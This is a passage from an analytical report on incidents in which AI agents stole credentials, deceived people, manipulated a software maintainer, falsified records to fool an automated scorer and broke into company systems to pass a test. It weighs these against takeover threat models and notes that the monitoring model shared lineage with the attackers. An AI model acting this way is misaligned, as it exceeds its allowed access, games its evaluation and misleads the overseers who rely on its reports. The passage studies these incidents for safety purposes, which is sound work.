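The incidents support the planning premise, except the part about considering takeover. Agents carried out long plans, revised them when they failed, and predicted how people and software would respond. The incidents also support the weak-inhibition premise for these models under these conditions, because agents stole credentials and deceived people to get a test result.

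The incidents don't show that any agent had a lasting goal. The agents came closest when they worked for results they wouldn't be around to see. The agent that started the main message board passed its notes to a successor with a larger budget, and others arranged for information to reach the group after their own runs had ended. A group can evidently keep a project going longer than any one member lasts. But this project was to pass ExploitGym, and it would have had little point once the test was over.

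There is also no evidence that the agents wanted control over people. The agent that manipulated the software maintainer wanted him to accept some code. OpenAI's agents tried to falsify their own records to mislead the automated scorer, and about 7% of those METR studied succeeded on a small scale. METR found only rare and weak signs that they wanted to deceive humans. No investigator reported finding a plan for takeover. People could still cut the agents off, and by 25 July OpenAI had stopped all training and use of the internal model.

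METR may have missed something worse. It relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to read the records, and copies of that model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI could remove confidential details from METR's published account, though METR says that nothing important to its conclusions was removed except where noted. The agents also compromised more of OpenAI's own systems after 13 July, outside the period that METR examined.

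According to The Decoder, METR had earlier proposed that investigations of this kind ask whether the agents would have done something more harmful in other circumstances. METR's agreement with OpenAI left that question out. The agents broke into a company when they thought this might help them pass a test, and we don't know what they would have refused to do if passing had required something more harmful.
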